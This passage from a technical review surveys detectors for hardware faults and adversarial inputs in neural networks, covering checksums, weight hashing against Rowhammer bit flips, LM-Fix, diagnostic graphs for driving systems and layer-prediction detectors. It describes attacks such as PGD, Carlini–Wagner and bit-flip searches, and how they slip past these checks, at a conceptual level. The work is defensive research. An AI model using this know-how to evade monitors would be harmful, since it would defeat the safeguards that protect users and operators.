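If a fault turns the 50 into 58, the second sum becomes 101 and the residual is 8. For 4,096-by-4,096 matrices, the check needs less than a thousandth as much arithmetic as the multiplication. *Revisiting Cauchy-Schwarz Norm Bounds for SDC Detection in LLM Inference* (2026) calls checksums the state-of-the-art protection for the matrix multiplications in language models.

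Rounding makes the two sides differ slightly even on healthy hardware, so the check needs a threshold. Khosla (2026), in *Calibrating the Checksum*, set one for bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in machine learning, for which the standard formula for rounding error fails. He measured nearly 80 million of these differences from 20,000 fault-free multiplications and extrapolated to a threshold that should give one false alarm per million multiplications. He then flipped bits in the results. The check caught 304 of 400 flips (76%) in the exponent, which sets a number's scale, short of the 90% target he had set before collecting any data. It caught none of 600 flips in the lowest digits, which changed a number by roughly 0.4% to 3%. Khosla also cites a 2025 study by Ma and colleagues in which checksums missed the corruption on 14 of 15 faulty machines.

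A checksum can also miss large errors that cancel. Adding 4 to two diagonally opposite corners of a rectangle of entries and subtracting 4 from the other two leaves every row and column sum unchanged. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) constructs a rectangular pattern that no unweighted row and column checksum can detect. Such a pattern is unlikely to arise by accident, like the two flow meters that both read 1 too high.

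Apart from these limits, a checksum cannot detect adversarial inputs because it tests only the product of *A* and *B*, not the matrices themselves. *Custom Algorithm-based Fault Tolerance for Attention Layers in Transformers* (2025) explicitly assumes that a separate mechanism protects the stored inputs, so the check can treat them as fault-free. If the image is adversarial, both sides of the comparison are computed from the adversarial values, so they agree.

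### Checks on the weights

An attacker can also alter the weights. A technique called Rowhammer lets them flip bits in a row of a memory chip that they cannot write to directly, by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows. In *HASHTAG*, Javaheripi and Koushanfar (2021) ran an attack that searches for the most damaging bits to flip. On ResNet18, an image classifier with 1,000 classes, an average of eight flips reduced accuracy from 68.8% to below the 0.1% expected from guessing.

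Their detector computes a short code, or hash, from a layer's weights before deployment and recomputes it while the network is running. It reads the weights one byte at a time and updates a running value:

*h*_i = *T*[*h*_{i−1} ⊕ *x*_i]

Here *x*_i is the next byte, ⊕ is bitwise XOR, and *T* is a shuffled table of the numbers 0 to 255. Since no two entries in *T* are equal, changing a single byte always changes the final value. If an attacker changes several bytes without knowing the secret order in which the detector reads them, the changes cancel with probability 1/256, or about 0.4%.

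The detector caught all 50 attacks on each of six image classifiers and raised no false alarms. It needed to check only one to five layers, which Javaheripi and Koushanfar chose by estimating where a changed weight would do the most damage. The attack was standard and did not try to avoid those layers, so the detector may not catch every attack that does. The lack of false alarms is more likely to hold, because unchanged weights always give the same hash.

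*LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) checks a large language model for corruption without hashing every weight, which would take longer. It runs the model on a fixed test input of about 200 tokens and compares the last layer's output with a stored copy. Any difference indicates corruption. The paper reports detecting more than 94% of single flipped bits and nearly all cases with several flips. To locate the fault, the method compares each layer's output on the test input with a stored reference, which control engineers call fault isolation.

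An adversarial input does not change the weights, so it cannot change their hash. It also cannot affect the language model's test, which uses its own input instead of the user's. High detection rates for these methods are therefore not evidence that they can detect adversarial inputs.

### Detectors that compare a network with what it usually does

Some hardware-fault detectors use relations that hold only most of the time. *DeepDyve* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) trains a much smaller network to imitate the main one and compares their labels. If the labels differ, the main network processes the image again and the system accepts its new answer. This works because the faults it targets are temporary, so the second run is likely to be correct.

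The small network detected 98% of the wrong labels that random bit flips caused on a set of German traffic signs, and 76% on CIFAR-10. Using it increased computation by 9.2% on CIFAR-10. Most of that increase came from false alarms, because the two networks disagreed on 8.4% of images even without a fault.

An adversarial image that fooled only the main network would make the labels differ, so the learned comparison could detect it. But the second run would give the same wrong label as the first, so the system would accept that label. Li and colleagues designed the method for faults inside the system and treat malicious inputs as a separate problem.

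In *A Low-cost Strategic Monitoring Approach for Scalable and Interpretable Error Detection*, Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2023) monitor the activations themselves. They add up the values in each feature map in a layer, then record the minimum and maximum of these sums and the nine values that divide them into tenths. They compare these with the ranges observed on fault-free images, and a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the values, classifies the result. Memory faults typically push a few activations to extreme values, while noise, blur and reduced contrast in the image shift many activations slightly.

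Across eight combinations of network and dataset, the monitor caught at least 98% of the faults that changed the network's output, and at least 96% of its alarms were correct. The share of correct alarms would be much lower in service, because hardware faults are normally rare, while faulty cases outnumbered fault-free ones by about two to one in the experiment. Unlike a hash, the monitor can react to a changed image, because its ranges describe the network's behaviour on clean images. However, the input faults tested were noise, blur and contrast changes, not perturbations optimised by an attacker.

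### Relations that hold only on clean data

A very small network shows where a relation of this kind comes from. The network has two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and two features that simply copy them, *h*₁ = *x*₁ and *h*₂ = *x*₂. Its score is

*s* = 3*h*₁ − 2*h*₂

and it answers "yes" if the score is positive. In all the clean data, the two inputs are equal. A detector that studies the features on this data will learn the relation *h*₁ = *h*₂, although nothing in the network requires it.

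| Case | Inputs (*x*₁, *x*₂) | Features (*h*₁, *h*₂) | Score *s* | Exact residuals (*h*₁ − *x*₁, *h*₂ − *x*₂) | Learned residual *h*₁ − *h*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Adversarial | (0.5, 1.5) | (0.5, 1.5) | −1.5 | (0, 0) | −1 |
| Unusual but harmless | (1.5, 0.5) | (1.5, 0.5) | 3.5 | (0, 0) | 1 |
| Computing fault in *h*₂ | (1, 1) | (1, 2) | −1 | (0, 1) | −1 |

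The adversarial input changes the answer and violates the learned relation by 1, but every equation in the network still holds. The harmless input violates the learned relation by the same amount although the answer is still "yes", so a detector that flags one by the size of its residual will also flag the other. The computing fault also gives a learned residual of −1, but it is the only case with a nonzero exact residual. A nonzero learned residual alone therefore shows that the features do not look like those of clean data, but does not show that anything is broken. Training a classifier to separate faults from attacks is a further step.

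The network has three internal signals, *h*₁, *h*₂ and *s*. Over all possible inputs, they depend on two unknowns, so one relation holds among them, the formula for the score. Over clean inputs, they depend on only one unknown, so two relations hold. The additional relation comes entirely from the data and is the redundancy the detector has gained. The detector could also learn that *s* = *h*₁ on clean inputs, but this adds no new check, because *s* − *h*₁ is always twice *h*₁ − *h*₂.

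The example also suggests why an attack might break a learned relation. Lowering both inputs by 0.5 keeps them equal and lowers the score by 0.5, whereas lowering *x*₁ by 0.5 and raising *x*₂ by 0.5 lowers the score by 2.5. An attacker with a limit on the size of each change will therefore prefer to make the inputs unequal, unless they know about the detector and must also preserve the relation.

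Larger networks appear to leave room for learned relations too. Hamadouche and Hussain estimated how many combinations of activations both vary on real data and affect the output. The estimate was 277 out of 1,024 dimensions for a network that reads handwritten digits, and 1,339 out of 4,608 for one trained on CIFAR-10. New networks with only that many neurons were almost as accurate as the originals, at 95.5% versus 96.6% on digits and 54.4% versus 54.5% on CIFAR-10.

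These figures do not directly measure how much a detector could check. Some of the discarded dimensions vary freely on clean data but have little effect on the output. The dimensions useful for detecting attacks affect the output strongly but hardly vary on clean data, like the difference between *h*₁ and *h*₂. The networks were also simple, and 54% is a low accuracy for CIFAR-10, so the proportions may differ in networks used in practice.

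### All the layers share one source

An exact relation between layers is like the display in the earlier flow-meter example, which adds up two meter readings. A learned relation is more like the relation between two measurements of one recording. Suppose a technician monitors an engine with a single microphone and finds that its high and low notes are normally about equally loud. If that balance changes, the sound is unusual. But both volumes come from the same microphone, so the technician cannot tell from them whether the cause is the engine, the microphone or something else in the room.

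The residual *r* = *z*_k − *R*(*z*_L), in which *R* estimates an earlier layer from the last one, is also a function of the image *x*, because *z*_k and *z*_L both are. The detector is in effect a second function applied to the same image, and the hidden layers contain no information about the scene that the image lacks. They may still make the signs of an attack easier to find, just as they make objects easier to recognise, but this has to be tested by experiment.

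Wheeler and colleagues' altitude check is partly vulnerable to a shared fault, because one blocked port disturbs both the altimeter and the airspeed calculation. The measurement of the flight path angle, however, does not depend on that port. In an image classifier, all the layers depend on the same input image. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, and an attacker who can adjust all 3,072 numbers can influence both sides of every comparison between layers.

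Using a second network does not fully solve this. Chen and colleagues' check compares different vision tasks, so the relation it tests comes from the scene, but one perturbation can affect both tasks if they use the same photograph. Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022) also point out in *Monitoring of Perception Systems* that comparing two classifiers trained on similar data will not reveal an error if both give the same wrong label.

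### How robots and vehicles use separate sensors

A self-driving car has physically separate sensors. Its cameras record light, its lidar measures distances with laser pulses, its radar uses radio waves, and its inertial sensors measure acceleration and rotation. Glare can blind a camera without affecting the lidar. If the camera and the inertial sensors disagree about how far the car has moved, at least one of them, or the software that processes its data, must be wrong.

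*Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2020) organises such comparisons in a diagnostic graph. Each point in the graph is a module, such as the program that estimates motion from camera images, and each arrow is a test that one module performs on another. For example, the map module can reject a satellite position that would put the car in a lake. The method comes from 1960s research on computers whose processors test each other. It assumes that a working module's test results are always correct, while a faulty module's results may be right or wrong.

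Suppose five modules form a ring, and each tests the next. If only module 5's test of module 1 fails, module 1 may be the only faulty one. But modules 1 and 2 may both be faulty, because module 1 could wrongly pass module 2, and module 2 could pass module 3. The ring can identify any single fault but not every pair. A graph of tests is *t*-diagnosable if the results always identify the faulty modules when there are no more than *t* of them. This requires at least 2*t* + 1 modules, so that most of them work, and each module must be tested by at least *t* others. The tests must also meet a condition on how they connect different groups of modules.

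The example in the 2020 paper locates a car using satellite positioning, a map, lidar, cameras and inertial sensors. It has 11 modules, and at least two tests target each one. That would be enough to identify two faults, but the tests do not connect the modules well enough, so the graph is only 1-diagnosable.

Tests across time can help, because a car cannot move instantly from one place to another. Antonante and colleagues took the three modules that run 100 times a second and linked their outputs at three successive moments. The graph for each moment is 1-diagnosable, and the combined graph of nine nodes is 3-diagnosable. The improvement is smaller than it sounds, because a module that is faulty at all three moments counts as three faults.

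### Testing diagnostic graphs in a driving simulator

The 2022 paper extends the method and tests it on Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. The paper defines a fault broadly enough to include cases where a neural network runs correctly but gives a wrong answer. This definition covers adversarial inputs better than IFAC's does, although the experiments involved no attacker.

Antonante and colleagues monitored the obstacle detectors for lidar, camera and radar, and the module that fuses their results. They compared the four outputs in pairs, with three tests for each of the six pairs. One test fails if the two outputs contain different numbers of obstacles in the area that both can see, another if they place a matching obstacle at least 2.5 metres apart, and the third if they assign it to different classes. Half of the pairs include the fused output. Those tests can expose an error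 in the fusion, but they are weaker evidence about a sensor than a comparison with another sensor, because the fused output is computed from the individual sensors.

The number of faults that the graph is guaranteed to identify depends on how reliable the tests are:

- If a test fails whenever anything it covers is faulty, the graph can identify up to five faults.
- If a test may also pass when everything it covers is faulty, as when the camera and lidar miss the same pedestrian, the number falls to three.
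- If a test may pass whenever there is any fault at all, no number is guaranteed.

Tests also raise false alarms, so the researchers compared several ways of interpreting the results. One finds the smallest set of faults that explains all the failed tests. Another, a factor graph, learns from examples how often each test misses a fault or raises a false alarm, then looks for the most probable set of faults. Of two simpler rules, one marks everything a failed test covers as faulty, and the other marks only the less reliable of the two sources. The researchers ran these methods on simulated hazards, including an overturned truck, a hidden pedestrian and a pair of turkeys. The table gives their accuracy on the 165 moments set aside for evaluation, using tests at a single moment.

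| Method | Identifying faults, overall | Faults in outputs | Faults in modules | Detecting whether any fault exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor graph | 93.3% | 96.7% | 83.0% | 76.7% |
| Smallest set of faults | 91.1% | 93.7% | 83.2% | 89.1% |
| Blame the less reliable source | 92.4% | 94.7% | 85.6% | 89.1% |
| Blame everything covered | 84.9% | 89.1% | 72.1% | 89.1% |

The factor graph was the best at identifying faults overall, but only narrowly. With 16 possible faults at each of 165 moments, it made 24 more correct judgements out of 2,640 than the rule that attributes a fault to the less reliable source. It was worse at determining whether any fault existed, because it sometimes treated a failed test as a false alarm. The accuracy figures are also high partly because many possible faults were absent at any given moment. The factor graph found only about 67% of the faults that were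 present, and about 85% of those it reported were real.

A further scenario, in which a deer crosses the road, shows the strength and limits of separate sensors. The radar detected the deer and the camera did not, so the two outputs disagreed and the monitor raised an alarm 7.2 seconds before the collision. The car needed only 1.4 seconds to stop. As the car came closer, the deer left the radar's field of view, and the camera and lidar both missed it, so the outputs agreed and the alarm stopped until the deer came back into the radar's view. In ten more runs with different light and weather, the alarm came an average of 7.5 seconds before the collision, with no false alarms.

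The factor graph's model of a test does not allow for this kind of agreement, because it treats each fault as a separate chance for the test to fail. If a test detects each fault 90% of the time, the model predicts that it will detect at least one of two faults 99% of the time. But a test that compares the number of obstacles will pass when both sensors miss the same deer.

The layers of an image classifier normally share errors, whereas a car's sensors do so only occasionally. If each layer of a 50-layer network counted as a module, then by the 2*t* + 1 rule, enough tests between layers could identify up to 24 faults. But an altered image reaches all 50 layers, so they count as one module and *t* is zero. A layer check may still detect activations unlike those of clean images, but there is no majority of unaffected layers from which to recover the right answer.

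## Checks that predict one layer's features from another's

In detectors that read a network's hidden layers, the closest equivalent of a parity relation is a model fitted on clean images to predict some activations from others. In the earlier two-feature network, the prediction was *h*₁ = *h*₂. Relations in a real network are nonlinear and approximate, so the predictor is usually a small neural network.

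A parity relation cancels the state exactly, but a fitted predictor cancels an image's content only to the extent that it can predict it. Clean images therefore leave a residual too, and the check can detect an attack only if the attack's residual can be distinguished from theirs.

### Rebuilding a layer from a compressed version

An early approach uses an autoencoder to predict a layer from itself. If *E* compresses the activations *z* into a shorter list of numbers and *D* rebuilds them, the residual is

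*r* = ‖*z* − *D*(*E*(*z*))‖²

If *E* and *D* were linear, the autoencoder would learn the flat surface that best fits the clean activations, and *r* would be the squared distance from that surface. This is the same geometry as in the flow-meter example, except that the surface comes from data instead of equations.

In 2020, *Adversarial Examples Detection and Analysis with Layer-wise Autoencoders* tested the idea on two types of classifier. The detector recorded the residual and the length of the compressed vector at each chosen layer. As an attack grew stronger, the residual generally changed more than the length, so the images were moving away from the surface of clean data more than along it.

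Detection depended heavily on the attack. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every pixel once, by a fixed amount, in the direction that raises the network's error. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, and the Carlini–Wagner attack (CW) optimises the margin between the wrong label and the right one. For a ResNet classifier on CIFAR-10, a detector fitted only on clean images had an AUC of 97.2% against FGSM, 77.3% against PGD and 74.3% against CW. Training the detector on examples of each attack raised the AUC to 97.4% against PGD and 95.0% against CW, but a defender rarely knows which attack to expect.

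FGSM images were already distinguishable from clean data in early layers, whereas images from the stronger attacks stayed close to clean data for several layers and diverged near the end. A strong attack might therefore be easier to detect by comparing an early layer with a late one.

### Predicting late features from early ones

Mumcu and Yilmaz built a detector on this comparison. They posted an early version as *Detecting Adversarial Examples* (2024) and published the method, Layer Regression, in *Universal and Efficient Detection of Adversarial Data* (2025). Let *a*₁ be the output of the first layer, *a*ₙ the output of the last, and *x*′ the adversarial version of an image *x*. An attacker has to keep the change to the input small and make the change to the output large, so Mumcu and Yilmaz conjecture that

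‖*a*₁(*x*′) − *a*₁(*x*)‖ < ‖*a*ₙ(*x*′) − *a*ₙ(*x*)‖

Suppose a function *f* predicts *a*ₙ from *a*₁ and is stable, meaning a small change in its input causes only a small change in its prediction. The attack then moves the real last layer far but barely moves the prediction. For example, if the error on the clean input is 0.2, the last layer moves by 5, and the prediction moves by 0.3, then the new error is at least 5 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 4.5.

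If *f* copied the network exactly, the residual would be zero for every image, including adversarial ones. The check works only if *f* is a smoother approximation that agrees with the network on clean images and disagrees with it on adversarial ones. Altimeter checks do not have this problem, because a more accurate model of the aircraft generally makes them more sensitive.

Choosing the layers involves a similar compromise. Mumcu and Yilmaz compared four choices of layers in an image transformer on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The table gives the AUC against PGD and against PIF, an attack that perturbs the image in patches.

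| Layers used to predict the final features | PGD | PIF |
|---|---|---|
| First attention layer | 69.7% | 74.4% |
| Fifth, sixth and seventh | 86.7% | 97.2% |
| Eighth, thirteenth and seventeenth | 75.1% | 74.6% |
| Last attention layer | 56.7% | 52.1% |

A small network struggles to predict the final features from the first layer because they are so far apart. Prediction is easier from the last attention layer, but the attack alters that layer along with the features it is supposed to check.

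The finished detector joins part of the activations from three layers, usually in the middle of the network, into one list. A separate network with two hidden layers uses this list to predict the feature vector just before the class probabilities, and the mean squared error of the prediction is the score. Against seven static attacks on six classifiers, the average AUC was 99% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and 97% on CIFAR-100. The lowest AUC for any combination was 85%.

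These averages may be somewhat optimistic. The predictor trains only on clean images, but for the transformer on CIFAR-100, Mumcu and Yilmaz used the layers that had performed best against PGD and PIF, two of the seven test attacks. They also tested only clean images that the classifier labelled correctly, so they would have missed any false alarms on harder clean images, which might leave larger residuals.

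The detector takes 0.4 milliseconds per image. A competing detector based on a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise, had a similar AUC but took three seconds. Mumcu and Yilmaz report a speed-up of 1.3 million times, but their timings imply about 7,500.

The method also worked on speech, with an AUC of 99% against FGSM. In one pair of recordings, the speech recogniser had a lower word error rate on the adversarial recording than on the clean one (40% versus 50%), but the adversarial recording's residual was 12 times as large. In this case, the residual measured more than how difficult the recording was.

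### Recovery Testing

Yun and colleagues predict in the opposite direction. They first posted their detector in May 2025 and later revised the paper. Recovery Testing is the part that rebuilds earlier layers from the last hidden layer, *z*_L. Each earlier layer *k* has its own small network *R*_k, and the error is

*e*_k = ‖*z*_k − *R*_k(*z*_L)‖²

An attack always increases this error if it moves the real layer much further than the rebuilt one. Suppose the error on the clean input is at most 1 before squaring, and the attack moves *z*_k by 5 and the rebuilt version by 1. The new error is then at least 5 − 1 − 1 = 3. The same is true if the rebuilt layer moves much further than the real one, and an attack leaves no trace in the error only if the two move together.

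The detector then combines the errors from all *n* rebuilt layers into one score:

RT = (log *n* − *H*) × log(mean of *e*_k)

The first factor measures how concentrated the errors are, and the second measures their average size. The detector uses the softmax formula to turn the errors into shares, and *H* is the entropy of those shares. When all the errors are equal, *H* equals log *n* and the first factor is zero. When one error dominates, *H* approaches zero. With three layers, errors of (2, 2, 2) give a score of 0, and errors of (2, 2, 8) give 1.06 × 1.39 ≈ 1.5.

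Yun and colleagues included the concentration factor because they expected attacks to cause large changes at only a few points in the network. On CIFAR-10, clean images produced fairly even errors across layers, while several attacks produced one or a few peaks. The size of the errors matters more for detection. Removing the concentration factor lowered the average AUC over five attacks from 96.4% to 95.4%, while removing the size factor lowered it to 86.4%.

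### Logit-layer Testing

Recovery Testing cannot check the step from *z*_L to the logits, because no later layer exists from which to rebuild them. Yun and colleagues cover this step with Logit-layer Testing. It applies a few mild transformations to the image, runs the classifier on each transformed copy, and compares the change in the output with the change in the features:

LT = average over the transformations of log(*H*_out × Δ*ℓ* / Δ*z*)

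Here Δ*z* is the average squared change in the activations of the chosen layers. Δ*ℓ* measures how far the class probabilities for the transformed copy are from giving the original label a probability of 1. *H*_out is the entropy of the original output, which is close to zero when one class has nearly all the probability and larger when the probability is spread across classes. The full formula also includes small constants to avoid taking the logarithm of zero.

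The transformations initially leave the image unchanged. Training on clean images then adjusts them to minimise the LT score, which favours transformations that alter the features but not the output. For example, a clean image with *H*_out = 0.1, Δ*ℓ* = 0.01 and Δ*z* = 2 would have a score of log(0.0005) ≈ −7.6. A transformation might easily change the label of an adversarial image that has only just crossed into the wrong class. If that image has *H*_out = 0.5, Δ*ℓ* = 0.8 and the same Δ*z*, its score is log(0.2) ≈ −1.6.

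Unlike Recovery Testing, this active test disturbs the input and measures the response, instead of only comparing activations the network has already computed.

### Combining the scores

The two scores have different scales, so the detector compares each one with the scores of clean images. It finds the score's percentile and converts that to the matching value of a standard normal distribution. A score at the clean median becomes 0, one at the 97.5th percentile becomes 1.96, and one at the 2.5th percentile becomes −1.96. The combined score is

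RLT = RT²_norm + LT²_norm

Because of the squares, a score at the 2.5th percentile adds about 3.84 to the total, the same as one at the 97.5th. If the two scores were independent on clean images, the total would follow the same chi-squared distribution that engineers use for two residuals. Yun and colleagues set the alarm threshold from clean images instead of assuming independence.

A low score does not necessarily mean good agreement under either formula. In Recovery Testing, the logarithm of the mean error is negative when that mean is below 1, so concentrating the errors in one layer can lower the score. Errors of (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) give a score of 0, but errors of (0.1, 0.1, 1) give about −0.09, even though one layer is much harder to rebuild.

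The Logit-layer Testing score can also fall when an attack is very strong. If the attack makes the network almost certain of the wrong label, *H*_out might drop to one millionth. Even with Δ*ℓ* = 0.8 and Δ*z* = 2, the score is then about −14.7, far below the clean example's −7.6.

Logit-layer Testing may detect PGD this way. On 12 combinations of network and dataset, essentially no PGD images scored above the upper limit the researchers had set from harmless changes. Yet in their main CIFAR-10 comparison, Logit-layer Testing had an AUC of 98.61% against PGD. Unusually low scores would explain both results, although the two tests used different networks. However, squaring also flags clean images whose scores are unusually low for harmless reasons.

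### Results against static attackers

The main comparison used a ResNet-110 classifier on CIFAR-10 and a DenseNet-121 on ImageNet. The table gives AUCs. The Square attack changes random square patches of the image and needs only the classifier's output scores, not its gradients.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, Recovery | CIFAR-10, Logit-layer | ImageNet, Recovery | ImageNet, Logit-layer | ImageNet, combined |
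|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.93% | 97.50% | 94.31% | 96.18% | 97.60% |
| PGD | 96.89% | 98.61% | 99.99% | 97.89% | 99.99% |
| CW | 99.99% | 97.08% | 92.18% | 94.06% | 91.19% |
| AutoAttack | 99.99% | 99.60% | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Square | 85.38% | 97.47% | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

Recovery Testing was weakest against the Square attack, but combining its score with that of Logit-layer Testing raised the AUC to 95.95%. Against the CW attack on ImageNet, however, the combined score did worse than either score alone.

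A more powerful predictor is not always better. Reducing the recovery networks from five layers to two raised the AUC against Square by 11 points but lowered it against PGD by two. This is consistent with the problem in Layer Regression, where a predictor that matches the network too closely also matches it on adversarial inputs.

On a vision transformer, the combined AUC against PGD was only 90.7% on CIFAR-10 and 84.5% on CIFAR-100, so the results for convolutional networks may not carry over to other designs.

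The very high AUCs also call for some caution. In a separate table for CIFAR-10, Yun and colleagues report the share of attacks that the combined detector flagged at different false positive rates. At a rate of 5%, it flagged 99.3% of PGD images, 90.5% of CW images, 88.9% of AutoAttack images and 84.8% of FGSM images. The lower figure for FGSM may reflect a weaker attack, since the perturbation limit was 8/255 (about 0.031) instead of 0.05. But the listed limit for AutoAttack was 8/255 in both tests, and the detector flagged only 93.9% of AutoAttack images even at a false positive rate of 50%. Those detection rates rule out an AUC above about 96%, which conflicts with the reported 99.99%, and Yun and colleagues do not explain the difference.

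The detector's main advantage is its modest size and computation. For ResNet-110, it adds 2.59 million parameters, about 1.5 times as many as the classifier has. BEYOND, which relies on a large external network, adds 20.62 million. BEYOND also uses 0.715 billion operations per image, compared with the detector's 0.491 billion. However, BEYOND had higher AUCs against the Square attack on CIFAR-10 (99.27%) and the CW attack on ImageNet (95.46%).

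Much smaller recovery networks can sometimes do almost as well. On CIFAR-100, Recovery Testing for ResNet-110 had an AUC of 99.84% against PGD with recovery networks three times the classifier's size, and 99.63% with networks 4% of its size. But for MobileNet, a classifier designed for phones, shrinking the recovery networks from 1.9 times the classifier's size to 7% of it lowered the AUC from 97.4% to 87.7%.

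All these methods depend on activations. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) instead tests whether small random changes to the weights affect the network's losses on a new input and on trusted inputs in similar ways. This test needs more computation, and the evidence on adversarial inputs is only preliminary.

### Where a perturbation grows

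Yun and colleagues tested their expectation of a few large changes directly, by comparing each clean image *x* with an altered version *x*′. They measured the average squared change per activation at each layer and its growth from one layer to the next:

*d*_k = ‖*z*_k(*x*′) − *z*_k(*x*)‖² / *D*_k  and  *A*_k = *d*_{k+1} / *d*_k

where *D*_k is the number of activations in layer *k*. For each transition between layers, they set a reference limit at the mean growth under random crops, mirror flips and random noise, plus three standard deviations. They did this for four classifiers on each of three datasets, which gave 12 combinations.

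At least one transition exceeded its limit in 3.57% of harmless changes and 87.51% of attacks. The rate was almost 100% for PGD, 94% for FGSM, 80% for AutoAttack and 76% for CW. In attacks, the largest value of *A*_k made up 70% of the total growth on average, but the researchers do not report this share for harmless changes, so the figure does not show that growth is more concentrated in attacks.

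Part of the contrast between attacks and harmless changes is expected. A successful attack turns a small change to the pixels into a large change in the output, so the change has to grow somewhere in the network. A detector in use cannot calculate *A*_k, because it has only the altered image. The test supports the reasoning behind Recovery Testing but does not measure how well the method works.

The largest growth occurred in different places across datasets and networks. On CIFAR-10, it most often came in the final step to the logits, which Recovery Testing does not check. On CIFAR-100 and for the ResNets on ImageNet, it usually came between the last two blocks of layers. For the two VGG networks on ImageNet, an older convolutional design, it most often came in the first stage.

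### Why small changes can become large

For a network with ReLU activations, which set negative values to zero, *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) gives a bound on the growth at each layer:

‖*δ*_k‖ ≤ *σ*_k ‖*δ*_{k−1}‖

Here *δ*_k is the change in layer *k*'s activations, and *σ*_k is the largest factor by which that layer's weights can stretch any vector. Ten layers that each stretch by up to 1.5 could enlarge a change 58-fold. With factors of 0.9, the change would shrink to about a third of its original size or less.

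The 58-fold growth is a worst case that occurs only if the change reaches every layer pointing in the direction that layer stretches most. Random noise spreads over many directions, so it usually grows much less. An attacker who follows gradients searches for the directions that affect the output most.

The bound covers the weights and the ReLU step, but many networks also contain normalisation layers, which rescale activations to a standard spread. If the original spread is small, rescaling enlarges any change. *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (Soleymani and Daneshmand, 2026) proved that sensitivity can then grow exponentially with depth, even if no layer's weights stretch any vector.

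Their theory predicts that perturbations grow much more if they add new directions to the data than if they are equally large but stay within the existing directions. Consistent with this, perturbations that added new directions reduced accuracy much more in experiments on CIFAR-10 and two simpler image datasets. This is encouraging for learned relations, which are most useful in directions where clean data hardly varies.

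*Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) attached a simple classifier to each layer of a ResNet-152 and attacked the network's final output. The probability of the attacker's chosen class rose only in the very last layers. Attacks on early or middle layers mostly affected the layers they targeted.

In *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?* (2025), adversarial images moved further from their correct class as they passed through a smaller ResNet. A classifier that used only features from the second to fourth layers still labelled 44% of them correctly. The early layers therefore kept some evidence of the correct class that was missing from the final output, and layer checks rely on this kind of disagreement.

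### Evidence that the weakness starts early

In *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, Siddiqui and Breuel (2021) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They divided trained networks into six groups of layers, reset some groups to random weights, and retrained those groups on adversarial images while keeping the rest fixed. If susceptibility came mainly from the late layers, retraining them should have removed it.

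Retraining only the late layers did not make the networks robust, but retraining the early ones greatly reduced their susceptibility. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, retraining the first layer gave the largest gain, and the improvement levelled off after the first seven. In the reverse experiment, Siddiqui and Breuel took a robust network and retrained its first two groups of layers on ordinary images. It lost its robustness but almost none of its accuracy on clean images. On ImageNet, the middle groups mattered as well.

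Plots of the activations also showed that adversarial images already differed substantially from clean ones after the first block of layers. After the fourth block, the two sets hardly overlapped. *Exploring Layerwise Adversarial Robustness Through the Lens of t-SNE* (2024) similarly found differences before the last convolutional layer, although it tested only one trained model of each design.

The two sets of findings are compatible because the layers where the disturbance becomes large need not be the layers where changing the weights can prevent it. Growth measurements identify the former, and retraining identifies the latter. An early layer may let through a small but harmful pattern that later layers amplify. Retraining the early layer can remove the pattern, but the later layers may be unable to reliably distinguish it from useful features.

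Which layers appear weak also depends on how researchers measure robustness. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of CNNs Layer by Layer* discusses an earlier method that measures how far an attacker must change two images before a group of layers gives the same output for both. By that measure, any group of layers that never gives two different images the same output counts as perfectly robust, even if its features are a poor basis for later layers.

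The early differences weaken an assumption behind Layer Regression, that early features stay close to their clean values. If an attack produces unusual early features, the predictor receives inputs unlike its training data, and its output becomes unreliable. The residual may still be large, but partly because the predictor is extrapolating, and unusual harmless images could cause the same error. In Yun and colleagues' tests, for example, a detector with a nominal false positive rate of 5% flagged 79% of clean images after heavy pixelation.

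## Checks that compare hidden layers with the output and its confidence

Other detectors compare classes instead of activations. They find the class whose clean training images produce hidden-layer activations most like the input's, and then check whether it matches the network's output. Classes are much easier to compare than thousands of activations, but comparing only classes discards information. An input's activations can be closest to those of the "dog" images and still be unlike those of any dog in the training data.

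The network already produces a confidence with its answer, without extra computation. Checking the hidden layers is worthwhile only if they provide information that the confidence doesn't.

### Why output confidence is a poor alarm

Softmax confidence depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of (4, 2, 0) give the first class a probability of 87%. If an attacker changes them to (1, 9, 0), the second class gets 99.95%. The formula has no option for "none of these classes" and does not measure how closely the image resembles the training data.

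Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring*, tested low confidence as a sign of an adversarial input for two classifiers trained on CIFAR-100. The AUC was 93% to 96% against CW and DeepFool, which searches for the smallest change that alters the label. It was only 50% to 56%, close to chance, against PGD and the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats small FGSM steps.

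The difference comes from where each attack stops. As configured in this test, CW and DeepFool stopped just after the wrong class overtook the right one, so confidence was low. BIM and PGD kept going until the network was confident in the wrong answer. CW also has a setting that controls the confidence of the wrong answer, so even the high figures depend on how the attacker sets it.

Confidence can also be too high when there is no attack. In *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues (2021) found that 63% of a VGG-16 classifier's mistakes on ordinary CIFAR-10 images had a confidence above 80%. In *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, Papernot and McDaniel (2018) showed CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles to a network that reads house numbers, and its average confidence was 52%.

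### An example with four layers

Suppose a network classifies photographs as cat, dog or bird, and it labels a new image "dog" with 98% confidence. At each of four hidden layers, a detector finds the 20 clean training images whose activations are most similar to the new image's and counts how many have each label.

| Layer | Cat | Dog | Bird | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
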